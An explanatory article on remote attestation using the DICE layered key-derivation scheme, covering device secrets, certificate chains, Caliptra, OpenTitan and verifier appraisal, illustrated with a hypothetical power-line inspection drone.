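# Remote attestation with layered device measurement (DICE) as a basis for trusting autonomous systems, and its limits

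## Remote attestation and the parts of an autonomous system it can report on

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, which that party can check before relying on the machine. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a family of specifications from an industry consortium called the Trusted Computing Group, makes this possible on small, cheap hardware. A device that uses DICE derives its keys from a secret in the chip and a fingerprint of each piece of software that starts.

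Remote attestation is needed whenever people must depend on a machine they cannot inspect. Consider a hypothetical drone that inspects power lines. A boot loader starts its operating system, the operating system starts the flight software, and a learned vision model with a settings file finds cracked insulators in the camera images. A traffic service must decide whether to let the drone into the airspace over a substation. Asking the drone for its serial number and software version is not enough, because a number in flash memory is easy to copy and an intruder who controls the drone also controls its answers. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) likewise says that an answer without proof is not enough when a device controls physical things or handles money.

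### Cryptographic terms

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from any amount of data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given file's hash. A *measurement* is a hash of code or data taken before the device uses it.

A *message authentication code* is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key recomputes the tag to check that the message came from a key holder and was not altered.

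A *digital signature* does this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A *certificate* is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or a property. In a *certificate chain*, the checker uses the key in each certificate to check the signature on the next, starting from a root key it already trusts.

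A *nonce* is a large random number that the checker makes up for a single exchange. If the device's signed reply includes it, nobody can pass off an earlier reply as a new one.

All of this depends on keys staying secret. An attacker can't feasibly guess a 256-bit key, since the Trusted Computing Group puts the number of possible keys at about 10<sup>77</sup>, compared with roughly 10<sup>67</sup> atoms in the Milky Way. But an attacker can exploit a bug in the software that holds a key, or steal a list of keys from the factory. Message authentication codes inherently carry the risk of a stolen list, because whoever checks them needs a copy of the device's secret. In *RIoT*, a Microsoft Research design for securing small connected devices, England, Marochko and colleagues (2016) called a manufacturer's database of such secrets a single point of attack. They preferred a chip that generates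 its own secret, with no record elsewhere, and signatures for everything that outside parties have to check.

### Who reports, who checks and who decides

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the common vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023.

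The *attester* is the device, or part of a device, that reports on its own software state, meaning all the code, configuration and stored data that determine what it will execute. Its signed claims are the *evidence*. The *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements that good software should produce, and issues a verdict. The *relying party* acts on the verdict. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's keys or properties in signed statements called *endorsements*. Without them, the verifier could not establish that a particular key is in a particular chip.

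In the substation case, the drone is the attester and the traffic service is the relying party. The manufacturer endorses the drone's keys and supplies the reference values. The verifier is a checking service that the traffic service has chosen to trust. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the verifier and the relying party may run on the same machine.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Their architecture reflects this distinction by having the verifier apply one policy to the evidence and the relying party then apply its own policy to the verifier's result. A traffic service might accept last year's flight software over an empty field but refuse it over a substation, even if the verifier's result is the same.

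The verifier's result can reach a relying party in two ways. In the *passport model*, the drone sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and presents it to any relying party. In the *background-check model*, the drone sends its evidence to the traffic service, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it and receives the result directly. The passport model is better for a drone that is likely to lose its data link on the way to the site, although the result becomes less current while the drone carries it.

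Software cannot be trusted to measure itself, because compromised software could record a false hash. In a layered device, each layer therefore measures the next one before starting it, and the later layer must be unable to alter the record. The bottom layer has nothing beneath it to measure it, so trust in it has to rest on an endorsement instead of evidence. This layer is the *root of trust*, the component that everyone has to assume works correctly.

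### Secure boot and measured boot

Under *secure boot*, each stage of a device's startup software checks that the next stage has a valid signature and refuses to run it otherwise. Under *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next stage, records the hash where later code cannot change it, and then runs the next stage regardless of the hash.

With only secure boot, the drone would not start unsigned malware, but the traffic service could not tell whether secure boot was switched on or which of the manufacturer's signed releases was running. The drone could be running an old release with a known vulnerability, because its signature would still be valid. With only measured boot, the drone would accurately record that its flight software had been tampered with but would still start it, and it could be in the air before anyone read the record. A device that has to resist tampering and also prove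 its state to others needs both secure boot and measured boot.

England and colleagues expected most connected devices to have secure boot and designed their attestation scheme to work alongside it, sharing the code that reads certificates. Combining the two can also save time. On the first boot after an update, the device checks the full signature, which is slow, and then computes a message authentication code (MAC) for the approved software using a key that only it can derive. On later boots, it checks the MAC instead, until the next update.

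### The Trusted Platform Module and DICE

Measured boot needs a safe place to store its results and a protected key to sign them. The older way to provide both is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that is traditionally a separate chip. The Trusted Computing Group and its predecessor have developed it for more than twenty years.

A TPM keeps measurements in special registers. Software cannot write a chosen value to a register and can only *extend* it, which means the TPM hashes the current contents together with the new measurement and stores the result. The final value therefore depends on every measurement since the device started, and on their order. The device also keeps a readable log of the measurements. When a verifier requests a report, the TPM signs the register values with a key that cannot be used to sign a fake report created outside the chip. The verifier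 then recomputes the register values from the log and checks whether they match the signed ones.

Birkholz and colleagues note that the TPM relies on another component to send it measurements. If the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker with physical access can also eavesdrop on the wiring between the two. Many processors now have a built-in TPM, which reduces that exposure but makes the attestation result depend on how well the processor isolates its own parts.

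DICE needs much less hardware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) is for designers who have no TPM. It requires a small routine that runs at every reset and a *unique device secret* (UDS), held in hardware, that only the DICE engine can read. The routine measures the *first measured code*, which runs immediately after it, and mixes that measurement with the UDS to produce a new secret, the *compound device identifier* (CDI). It then shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset and passes the CDI to the first measured code. Each layer treats the next in much the same way. It erases its own secrets before handing over control and leaves a certificate that records what it measured. A verifier follows the resulting chain of certificates back to the manufacturer's root key.

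A TPM isolates its keys from other software and can use them at any time. In the scheme of England and colleagues, the most sensitive keys exist only briefly during boot, so software that starts later cannot steal them. This allows the hardware to be very cheap, but the design relies on every layer to erase its secrets properly. A TPM-based device depends less on its boot software to do this. The Trusted Computing Group has specified an add-on, the DICE Protection Environment, that holds the secrets for the layers. Basic DICE also lacks some features of a typical TPM chip, including a random number generator and general key storage.

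TPMs and DICE differ in what a device can leave out of its report. A verifier cannot interpret a TPM register without every measurement that went into it. A DICE device can send the certificate chain for one application and omit the others, and the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that DICE has no standard way to find every chain on the device. On a phone this protects privacy, because a bank can check its own application without learning what else the owner has installed. But a traffic service that wants to know about everything running on a drone needs a policy or design that prevents such omissions.

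Large products often use both, with a TPM for the main operating system and DICE for the controllers around it. The Trusted Computing Group also promotes DICE for taking the first measurement on devices that already have a TPM.

The ideas in DICE go back to RIoT. England and colleagues argued in 2016 that a TPM would add too much cost and power consumption to a tiny device, and that a compromised TPM is unlikely to have a second TPM to help it recover. Their paper already describes the per-device secret, the hardware latch that hides it and the derived key, under slightly different names. Dennis Mattoon, one of the paper's authors, worked on both RIoT and the DICE specification, according to the author's note in his *Securing Industrial IoT Sensors, part 3*. Microsoft Research's *RIoT Reference Architecture* (2019) later presented DICE as the industry standard on which RIoT is built. The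 Trusted Computing Group lists a revision of the hardware specification from March 2018, and the current one dates from August 2024. Chip makers adopted DICE early, and *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) names NXP and Microchip among them.

### What shapes the drone's behaviour

The inspection drone uses DICE. A small aircraft has little weight or power to spare, and Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, observe that these constraints keep many conventional security measures off small drones altogether. Above the DICE engine, the boot loader is layer 0, the operating system is layer 1 and the flight software is layer 2. (Some documents, the RIoT paper among them, give the number zero to the fixed code underneath, which pushes everything else up by one.)

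The vision model consists of a large file of learned numbers, plus settings such as the confidence level at which it flags an insulator as cracked. The flight software loads these as data, so the evidence covers them only if the designer has made some layer measure them.

Other influences lie partly or wholly outside the measured layers:

- **Peripheral firmware.** Sharifi and colleagues describe a typical small drone as an onboard computer and a flight controller, connected to a positioning module, motion sensors, cameras, laser ranging and radios. Some of these parts have processors and firmware of their own, often from different suppliers. A measurement of the main computer's software gives no information about them. The IETF architecture allows for a *composite device*, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects it, but this works only for parts that can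 attest.
- **Sensor readings.** Most small drones navigate by GPS alone, and civilian GPS signals carry no encryption, so a transmitter sending false signals can mislead a drone about its position while its software stays exactly as the manufacturer shipped it. A second navigation source, such as inertial sensors, gives the drone something to compare the signal with. Signing the readings does not solve the problem. The Trusted Computing Group has another design, MARS, that can sign sensor values along with software measurements, and it concedes that the signature shows only that nobody altered the value after the sensor delivered it.
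- **Radio commands.** Jamming the control link can make a drone hover, fly home or land, depending on its settings. Sharifi and colleagues also recount an experiment in which researchers injected commands into a drone over a Wi-Fi link. The attack depended on an obsolete encryption scheme, and stronger encryption and authentication of the link are the usual repair. In either case, correct flight software may be doing just what its programmers intended.
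- **Surroundings.** Low sun or wet snow on an insulator changes what the camera records, and the same model with the same settings may then miss a crack that it would have found the day before.

The traffic service therefore needs answers to three questions about any evidence the drone sends. The first is whether the evidence is genuine, meaning that this drone's own hardware and measured software produced it. The second is whether it is complete and current, meaning that it covers every part that matters in its present state. The third is what having exactly the right software implies about how the drone will behave over the substation.

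## Deriving device keys from a hardware secret and measured software

A verifier can check that the drone's evidence is genuine because the drone computes its keys from both its hardware secret and its measured software. The keys change if the software is altered or if the same software runs on a different drone.

### One boot step

The Trusted Computing Group's 2024 hardware requirements set the order of events between a reset and the start of the first measured code:

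1. The device resets. This starts the DICE engine and typically opens read access to the UDS.
2. The engine hashes the first measured code. It may also hash hardware settings and configuration data that affect how that code runs.
3. The engine puts the UDS and the measurement through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The result is the CDI.
4. The engine shuts off access to the UDS until the next reset and erases every trace of it from memory.
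5. The engine writes the CDI to a place that only the first measured code can reach, then jumps to a fixed entry point inside that code.

The entry point must lie inside the code that the engine hashed, because a jump to any other address would run unmeasured code.

Chip designers can shut off access to the UDS by storing it in memory that allows one read per reset, or by providing an instruction that disables access. They can also add hardware that releases the UDS only while the processor is executing the engine's own instructions, or run the engine on a separate secure processor. An engineer with a debugger could otherwise halt the chip halfway through step 3 and read the secret, so while a debug port is active, any attempt to read the UDS, even by the engine, must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. A drone that boots with an active debug port therefore cannot compute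 its usual CDI or the keys that depend on it.

For step 3, the Trusted Computing Group gives two acceptable functions:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

Here H is a hash function, FMC is the first measured code, and || joins two values end to end. HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function, with the UDS as its key and the measurement as its message.

With either function, someone who learns the CDI and the measurement still cannot work out the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group nevertheless rates HMAC as stronger. It credits HMAC with as many bits of security as the hash has bits of output, and the hash alone with only about half as many, so the ratings for a 256-bit hash are 256 and about 128 bits. The lower rating is based on how hard it is to find any two inputs with the same hash, which is much easier than recovering an input from its hash. An attacker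 who wants the UDS has to recover the input, so the simple hash is not known to be breakable here. But cryptographers designed HMAC specifically to combine a secret key with public data, and its rating applies directly to this use.

Manufacturers can choose the function that derives the CDI, because nobody outside the device recomputes it. The length of the UDS matters more than this choice, because no key derived from the UDS can be stronger than the UDS. A device with a 128-bit UDS therefore cannot have 256-bit security anywhere in its attestation.

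### Repeating the step for each layer

The first measured code can repeat step 3 with its CDI in place of the UDS. It hashes the next layer, combines that hash with its own CDI and passes the result on:

CDI<sub>n+1</sub> = HMAC(CDI<sub>n</sub>, H(layer n+1))

Since the function is one-way, layer 2 cannot use its own CDI to find the CDI of layer 1. Layer 1 must also not leave a copy of its CDI in memory where layer 2 can find it. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, an implementation guide that specifies many details the Trusted Computing Group leaves open, adds that a layer must not offer later layers any service that uses its CDI. An operating system kernel needs particular care because it keeps running after it starts other programs. It must prevent those programs from accessing its CDI, and destroy the CDI once it no longer needs it.

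### Device identity keys, alias keys and certificates

A CDI is secret, so the device cannot send it to a verifier as proof. Instead, the device uses each CDI to seed a key generator, in place of the usual random number. The generator then produces the same key pair at every boot, as long as the device and the measured software are the same. The device can therefore recompute its private keys instead of storing them.

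The simplest DICE designs follow RIoT and use two kinds of key. Trusted Firmware (2022), an open-source project that writes low-level software for Arm processors, describes both. The *device identity key* is the device's long-term identifier. Layer 0 creates it from its CDI and never releases the private key. Layer 0 also creates an *alias key*, a key pair that it passes to the next layer. The alias key depends on that layer's measurement, so it identifies this device running this particular software. In a device with more layers, each layer creates an alias key for the one above.

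Layer 0 uses the device identity key to sign a certificate containing the alias public key and the measurement of the software that received the alias key. This makes layer 0 an *embedded certificate authority*, a certificate issuer inside the device. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the device identity key once, at the factory. The device then issues all the other certificates itself at boot, without needing a network connection.

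Google limits these keys to signing certificates. Software that has to answer a verifier creates one more key, certifies it and uses it to sign the evidence. A certificate can mark a program as one that will never start another layer, and a verifier will then reject any certificate that the program issues for a further layer. The DICE engine usually has no reliable clock, so Google's profile sets the certificates to expire in the year 9999, and verifiers need another way to tell whether evidence is recent.

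DICE can keep the operating system's certificate in ordinary memory that the operating system controls, so it does not need protected storage for measurements like the registers in a TPM. A compromised operating system could delete the certificate, but it could not forge one with a different measurement, because the boot loader has already erased the signing key. It also could not reuse an old certificate from a clean operating system, because it would lack the matching private key.

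In his slides on DICE, Mihalcea notes that the design needs no permanent storage beyond the UDS and supports both explicit and implicit attestation. In explicit attestation, the verifier reads the measurements in the certificates. In implicit attestation, the verifier already knows which public key a particular drone has when it runs approved software, so the drone only has to prove that it holds the private key. The manufacturer's certificate does have to be kept somewhere, but it isn't secret, so it can go in ordinary flash memory or a server can supply it on request.

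### Three layers in the drone

The values below are invented and shortened to four hexadecimal digits. Real ones are usually 64 digits or longer.

The drone's UDS is 7c41. At reset, the DICE engine hashes the boot loader and gets a3f0. It computes HMAC(7c41, a3f0) = 52e9, locks the UDS and gives 52e9 to the boot loader as CDI<sub>0</sub>.

The boot loader uses 52e9 to generate the device identity key, whose public half is 18b6. The manufacturer certified 18b6 at the factory. The boot loader then hashes the operating system, gets 90cd and computes CDI<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(52e9, 90cd) = e70b. From e70b it generates an alias key with public half 4fa2. It signs a certificate stating that 4fa2 belongs to software with measurement 90cd, erases 52e9 and the private device identity key, and starts the operating system.

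The operating system hashes the flight software and gets 2b77. It computes CDI<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(e70b, 2b77) = 1d8c, generates an alias key pair with public key c635, and certifies c635 with the private key that matches 4fa2. It then erases e70b and the private key it used for signing, and starts the flight software.

Now suppose that one byte of the operating system changes.

| Item | Before | After |
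|---|---|---|
| UDS | 7c41 | 7c41 |
| Boot loader measurement | a3f0 | a3f0 |
| CDI<sub>0</sub> | 52e9 | 52e9 |
| Device identity public key | 18b6 | 18b6 |
| Manufacturer's certificate | for 18b6 | the same certificate |
| Operating system measurement | 90cd | 06f1 |
| CDI<sub>1</sub> | e70b | b82d |
| Operating system's alias public key | 4fa2 | 9e13 |
| Operating system's certificate | 4fa2 and 90cd, signed with 18b6's private key | 9e13 and 06f1, signed with 18b6's private key |
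| Flight software measurement | 2b77 | 2b77 |
| CDI<sub>2</sub> | 1d8c | 6a54 |
| Flight software's alias public key | c635 | f04e |
| Flight software's certificate | c635 and 2b77, signed with 4fa2's private key | f04e and 2b77, signed with 9e13's private key |

The flight software and its measurement are unchanged, but its secret, key and certificate are new because they depend on the operating system underneath. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes the same effect on phones, where every combination of firmware images produces its own set of keys.

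If the changed byte came from an official update, the manufacturer does not have to certify anything again, because the device identity key is still 18b6. The verifier only has to start accepting 06f1 as a measurement.

If the byte came from an intruder, the altered operating system receives b82d and cannot compute the old secret e70b, because that requires 52e9, which the boot loader has erased. The intruder could still make the operating system certify a false measurement of the flight software, since the operating system does that measuring. This would not help, because the boot loader has already certified 06f1, which the verifier does not recognise.

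A change to the flight software alone would affect only the last four rows of the table. A change to the boot loader would change the CDIs and keys at every layer, including the device identity key. The UDS and the measurements of the operating system and flight software would stay the same.

### The cost of changing layer 0

If the manufacturer sends five hundred drones a fix for a boot loader bug, each drone will have a new device identity key after its next reset. The factory certificates are for the old keys, so no chain of certificates connects the new keys to the manufacturer's root key. The Trusted Computing Group says that a changed CDI may require the device to be endorsed or certified again, and it leaves the method to the manufacturer.

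This is awkward in the field because the manufacturer has to collect five hundred new public keys and be sure that each came from a real drone with the corrected boot loader. If it had kept a copy of every UDS, it could calculate the new keys itself, because the derivation is repeatable. But it would also have the kind of secret database that England and colleagues warned about.

The change of identity is useful if a CDI has leaked. Anyone who has the CDI of an approved boot loader may be able to impersonate the drone. The Trusted Computing Group suggests updating the first measured code to make the leaked value obsolete. If a bug in the boot loader caused the leak, the update that fixes the bug also changes the CDI.

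A manufacturer can avoid most of these changes by making layer 0 very small and putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite, although any bug in that layer is then permanent. The Trusted Computing Group allows this design, which is why the 2024 document uses the term "first measured code" where earlier versions used "first mutable code".

In Google's design, the DICE engine derives the long-term key directly from the UDS, without using any measurement. The engine uses this key to sign a certificate for layer 0's key, then destroys the long-term key's private half before layer 0 starts. A new boot loader therefore gets a new key and a new certificate under the same device identity. Android's read-only boot code likewise derives a permanent key pair from the UDS, and each stage then certifies the next. The certificates also record conditions such as whether the phone started in normal or debug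 mode.

Google's profile needs a more capable engine than basic DICE, because the engine has to generate keys and sign certificates as well as compute hashes. Google advises hardware designers to reserve about 8 kilobytes of read-only memory for it, in addition to the cryptographic routines. A manufacturer can add the profile to an existing chip with a basic engine by putting the extra steps in the first piece of firmware and using that firmware's CDI as its UDS. The earlier problem then returns, because any change to that firmware invalidates the factory certificate.

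Google's profile gives manufacturers several ways to certify the permanent key in the first place:

- The manufacturer generates the UDS and its certificate beforehand, programs the UDS into the chip and destroys its own copy.
- The chip makes its own UDS from internal and external random data, and a certificate authority in the factory certifies the public key.
- The chip makes its own UDS in the same way, but the manufacturer records only a hash of the public key. An online authority issues the certificate later, when somebody asks for it.

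Under this profile, a blank chip uses a UDS of all zeros. Before shipping a device, the factory therefore checks that a UDS of all zeros does not reproduce the device's CDIs. A match would mean that nobody had programmed the secret.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into processors and other data-centre chips. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that maintains it, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Caliptra has two long-term keys, one for the manufacturer and one for the owner.

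In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the read-only boot code first derives the manufacturer's device identity from the UDS and a fixed label, then clears the UDS. It next derives the owner's device identity by mixing in random bits that the owner has burned into the chip. It certifies the owner's key with the manufacturer's key, then erases the manufacturer's private key. It checks and measures the firmware only after these steps. It then derives an alias key for the first firmware layer, certifies it with the owner's key and erases the owner's private key. The first firmware layer does the same for the main firmware.

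Firmware updates therefore change only the alias keys. The owner's key also offers some protection against somebody who copied the UDS before the chip was delivered, because that person can compute the manufacturer's key but not the owner's key without the random bits. The owner has to record the new key safely during installation. A signature from the manufacturer's key is not enough to authenticate it, because a thief with the UDS could use that same key to certify a false one.

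Caliptra also keeps measurement registers like those in a TPM, although DICE does not require them. The boot code extends two registers with the firmware measurement and with settings such as whether debugging is on. It derives the first alias secret from one of these registers, which it clears before every firmware update. The other accumulates measurements across updates until a full restart, so it reflects everything that has run since the last one. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra can start up and generate its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds.

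OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, has a Creator Identity key, which the chip maker endorses, and an Owner Identity key, which changes when the chip is transferred to a new owner. *Device Attestation* explains that the first updatable stage of OpenTitan's firmware cannot hide its secrets from the stages that follow, so the chip does not derive the Creator Identity key during an ordinary boot. When the chip needs new certificates, the operating system's kernel leaves a request in a register that survives a reset and restarts the chip. The early firmware finds the request, derives the key, signs the certificates and wipes the key before it continues. An attacker who takes over a later stage would therefore usually find no copy of the key to steal.

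OpenTitan also has the layer 0 problem, since an owner's update to the early firmware may invalidate both the Creator Identity key and its certificate. The chip maker can instead leave that certificate self-signed and list valid devices in an online registry, so that a single chip's certificate can be replaced or revoked. Anyone checking the chip's origin then has to trust the registry, which must accept new entries only from authenticated parties.

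### Configuration, mode and sealed data

So far, each CDI in the drone has depended on one hash of code. But two drones can run the same code with different settings, and a traffic service may want to know whether one has its debug port open. Google's profile therefore uses five inputs for each layer.

| Input | What it represents | Used for attestation | Used for sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A hash of the next program | Yes | No |
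| Configuration | Security settings, such as debug ports, boot source and software version | Yes | No |
| Authority | The public keys that secure boot accepts | Yes | Yes |
| Mode | Not configured, normal, debug or recovery | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden | An optional value that never appears in a certificate | Yes | Yes |

If a program is too large to hash in full at startup, the code input can be the root of a hash tree over its parts. The device then has to check each part against the tree whenever it loads that part, for as long as the program runs.

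*Sealing* means encrypting stored data so that only the same device in the same state can decrypt it. The inspection drone might seal its radio keys and its photographs of the substation so that someone who removes the memory card cannot read them. A key based on the ordinary CDI would be a poor choice because the drone would lose access to the sealed data after every software update.

Google's profile solves this by giving each layer two CDIs. They come from a key derivation function (KDF), which turns one secret into others, and a different text label for each keeps them separate:

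Attestation CDI = KDF(previous attestation CDI, H(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden), "CDI_Attest")

Sealing CDI = KDF(previous sealing CDI, H(authority, mode, hidden), "CDI_Seal")

For the first layer, the UDS takes the place of the previous CDI in both formulas. The attestation CDI changes with every software update, but the sealing CDI changes only when the accepted signing keys, the mode or the hidden value changes.

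The last two inputs are useful in maintenance and resale. If a technician starts the drone in debug mode, its sealing key changes, and the stored photographs stay unreadable until the drone returns to normal mode. When the operator sells the drone, a new hidden value permanently changes the sealing key, so the buyer cannot decrypt the seller's data. The hidden value also goes into the attestation CDI, so the drone gets new alias keys.

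A sealing CDI does not depend on the code hash, so any program that boots at that layer receives the same secret. Its safety therefore depends on secure boot, and Google warns that sealing works well only when the two are combined. Even with secure boot, an old, vulnerable release with a valid signature can open data that a newer release sealed, unless the hardware also ties the sealing key to the software version.

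### The DICE Protection Environment

In every design so far, at least some layers handle secrets directly. The boot loader, the operating system and any later layer must each derive and erase keys correctly, and their code often comes from different suppliers. A single mistake can expose a CDI, which stays valid as long as the software it belongs to is unchanged.

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024) describes a component that does this work for all the layers. It keeps the CDIs and private keys internally and gives each layer only a *context handle*, a temporary reference that the layer presents to request an operation.

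In the drone, the DICE engine's boot code would open a session with the protection environment, supply the UDS and request a context based on the boot loader's measurement. It would pass the resulting handle to the boot loader, which would measure the operating system, use the handle to request the next context and pass a new handle to the operating system. The operating system would do the same for the flight software. When the traffic service requests evidence, the flight software would use its own handle to request the certificate chain, a certified signing key and a signature over the nonce. The CDIs can be the same as without the protection environment, so an existing design can be converted to use it.

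A stolen handle is much less useful than a stolen CDI. It works in only one session, and each command that uses it cancels it and returns a new one if more commands are to follow. A handle must be practically impossible to guess, because whoever holds it can issue commands. The boot loader can stop the next layer from creating further contexts, which is sensible if that layer never starts another program.

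According to the Trusted Computing Group, this reduces the risk that an attacker extracts a CDI through a software bug or by observing physical effects such as power use. A CDI is also less likely to be written to disk when a device hibernates or moves memory contents to storage. Only one piece of software has to implement the cryptography correctly. Booting may also be faster, because the device can start several layers while the protection environment is still computing keys for the first.

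The protection depends on how the environment is isolated, and the Trusted Computing Group sets no minimum strength. A manufacturer can use a separate security processor or rely on the operating system kernel to keep other programs out of the environment's memory. Relying on the kernel would not help the drone much if an intruder took over the kernel.

The Trusted Computing Group also cautions that a protection environment does not fully make up for vulnerable firmware. An intruder who takes over the running flight software also gets its working handle. The private key stays hidden, but the intruder can use the handle to get signatures from the environment, and the certificate will still show the measurement of the original flight software.

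Several projects already provide such an environment. Caliptra offers one to the other parts of its chip. Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment* describes another, for small Arm processors. When a layer is complete, this environment computes both of Google's CDIs, generates the attestation key and signs the certificate with the previous layer's key. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment Command Response Buffer* (2025) defines a standard way for a processor to exchange commands with a protection environment.

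## How a verifier checks the evidence

Once the inspection drone has booted, its flight software has a key pair and a chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer. When the drone asks for clearance over the substation, it uses them to answer a challenge:

1. The verifier makes up a nonce, here 5e17, and sends it to the drone.
2. The flight software signs the nonce with the private key that matches c635.
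3. The drone returns the signature and its certificate chain.
4. The verifier follows the chain from the manufacturer's root key up to c635, checking the signature on each certificate. It then uses c635 to check the signature on the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the measurements in the certificates with its reference values.
6. The verifier issues a verdict, and the traffic service applies its own policy to it.

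The signature on the nonce proves only that someone with the flight software's private key replied after the verifier sent the challenge. The verifier has to read the certificates to find out what that software is. Ordinary certificate-checking software, such as a web browser's, would stop after step 4 and accept a drone with an altered operating system, because that drone also has a valid chain. Its boot loader has correctly certified the altered software, so only the comparison in step 5 detects the alteration.

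### The DiceTcbInfo extension

The Trusted Computing Group has defined a certificate *extension* (an extra block of data inside the certificate) called DiceTcbInfo, which holds the measurements of a layer. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a device on which its security depends. This description follows version 1.3 of the group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft that carries a warning not to design products from it. The group took public comments on the draft from 23 July to 21 September 2026, and no final version seems to have followed yet. Designers who need a settled text can use version 1.1 (2024).

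The right-hand column below shows what the boot loader might write about the drone's operating system. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Content | Drone's operating system |
|---|---|---|
| vendor, model | Who produced the measurement, and the product name | Example Aero, Inspector |
| version | The release label | 4.2 |
| svn | The security version number, which goes up when a release fixes a security flaw | 7 |
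| layer | The position in the boot sequence | 1 |
| index | A number that separates several components of the same type | absent |
| type | A machine-readable description of the measurement | absent |
| fwids | One or more digests (hashes) of firmware or settings, each with the name of its hash algorithm | SHA-256, 90cd |
| flags | Operating conditions, such as debug mode | all 0 |
| flagsMask | Which of the flags are meaningful | debug, recovery |
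| vendorInfo | Anything else the supplier wants to record | absent |
| integrityRegisters | Named digests for measurements that build up, such as a series of updates | absent |

Every field is optional, so the verifier's policy has to state which ones it requires. For instance, if the policy sets a minimum security version number, the verifier has to reject any certificate that omits the version number. If a layer combines code from two suppliers, or depends on settings burned into the chip, its certificate can hold a list of these structures, one for each measurement.

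The layer below sets the flags. Four of them mean that the software is not configured for normal operation, is insecure, is recovering from a failure or is open to debugging. Others mean that it is vulnerable to replayed messages or unauthorised updates, or that nothing measures it again after it loads. A 1 is always a warning, so a report with all zeros appears to show no problems.

The mask matters because a zero can also mean that nobody checked. If the mask marks the debug flag as meaningful, a zero in that flag means that debugging is off. Otherwise the verifier must ignore the flag and treat the debug state as unknown. If a certificate has flags but no mask, the verifier treats all the flags as meaningful. A verifier that ignores the mask could accept a drone whose debug state the boot loader had not determined.

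The Trusted Computing Group also requires anything that changes a layer's CDI to appear in the certificate for the key derived from that CDI. Its *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) already had a narrower rule that covered only measurements. The 2026 draft covers every input that can change the CDI and also requires the CDI to change whenever the evidence does.

Both halves of the rule are necessary. If the drone's debug setting changed the CDI but did not appear in the certificate, the boot loader would certify the new key as usual, and the verifier could not tell that debugging was on. If the setting appeared in the certificate but did not affect the CDI, the operating system would have the same key pair in both modes. Somebody could then copy the private key while debugging was on and use it later with the certificate from an ordinary boot.

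The rule exempts values that nobody can physically change on the device. Google's profile also exempts the hidden input, so after a resale a verifier would see new keys with the same claims as before.

The Trusted Computing Group recommends marking the extension as *critical*. Under the general rules for certificates, software that does not understand a critical extension must reject the whole certificate, so an ordinary certificate checker cannot accept the chain while ignoring the measurements. The group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), also a draft, advises verifiers not to take claims from a certificate's name fields, even though these may contain serial numbers or firmware identifiers. The names help the verifier put the chain in order, because the issuer name in each certificate must match the subject name in the certificate one layer down.

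### Appraisal from the bottom layer up

The verifier evaluates the evidence in a process called *appraisal*. It starts at the bottom layer because whoever controls a layer can sign any claim about the layers above it, but cannot alter what the layer below has certified about the one they control.

The intruder's operating system from the earlier example has the measurement 06f1. It starts altered flight software but certifies it with the approved measurement, 2b77.

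A verifier needs to start with the factory certificate and work upwards. In this example, the top certificate would pass if checked alone, because it has a valid signature and the right measurement, 2b77. The factory certificate records the boot loader's measurement, a3f0, and the key 18b6. Since a3f0 is an approved boot loader, the verifier can trust the measurement it certified for the operating system, 06f1. That value is not on the approved list, so the verifier disregards the top certificate, which the operating system issued.

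A verifier that requires a match at every layer reaches the same yes-or-no result whatever order it checks the layers in. The order matters when the verifier reports on each layer separately or uses a claim from one certificate to decide what to check next. Here, the correct result for the flight software is "unknown", but a verifier that appraised each certificate independently would report it as good.

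These steps do not check the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a device's trustworthiness comes partly from design reviews, manufacturing audits and physical security, which a verifier cannot check during the exchange.

### The appraisal as an algorithm

Before it starts, the verifier needs the manufacturer's root key, its reference values, a policy and a record of the nonces it has issued. It then works through these steps:

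1. If the reply does not contain a nonce that is still waiting for an answer, refuse.
2. Make the manufacturer's root key the *trusted key*.
3. Take the next certificate up the chain. If the trusted key does not verify its signature, or a revocation list covers it, refuse.
4. Look up the reference values for the component in this certificate. If there are none, return "unknown" and stop. If the digest or any other required field does not match, refuse.
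5. For each flag that the policy requires to be off, refuse unless the flag is 0 and the mask marks it as meaningful.
6. Make the public key in this certificate the trusted key. If more certificates remain, go back to step 3.
7. If the chain ended before reaching the flight software, refuse.
8. Use the trusted key to check the signature on the nonce. Accept if it is valid and refuse if it is not.

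The nonce appears in the first and last steps because comparing two numbers is quick and rejects old replies, while checking the signature requires a key that the verifier must establish first. Step 7 prevents a drone from omitting its upper layers and answering with the operating system's key.

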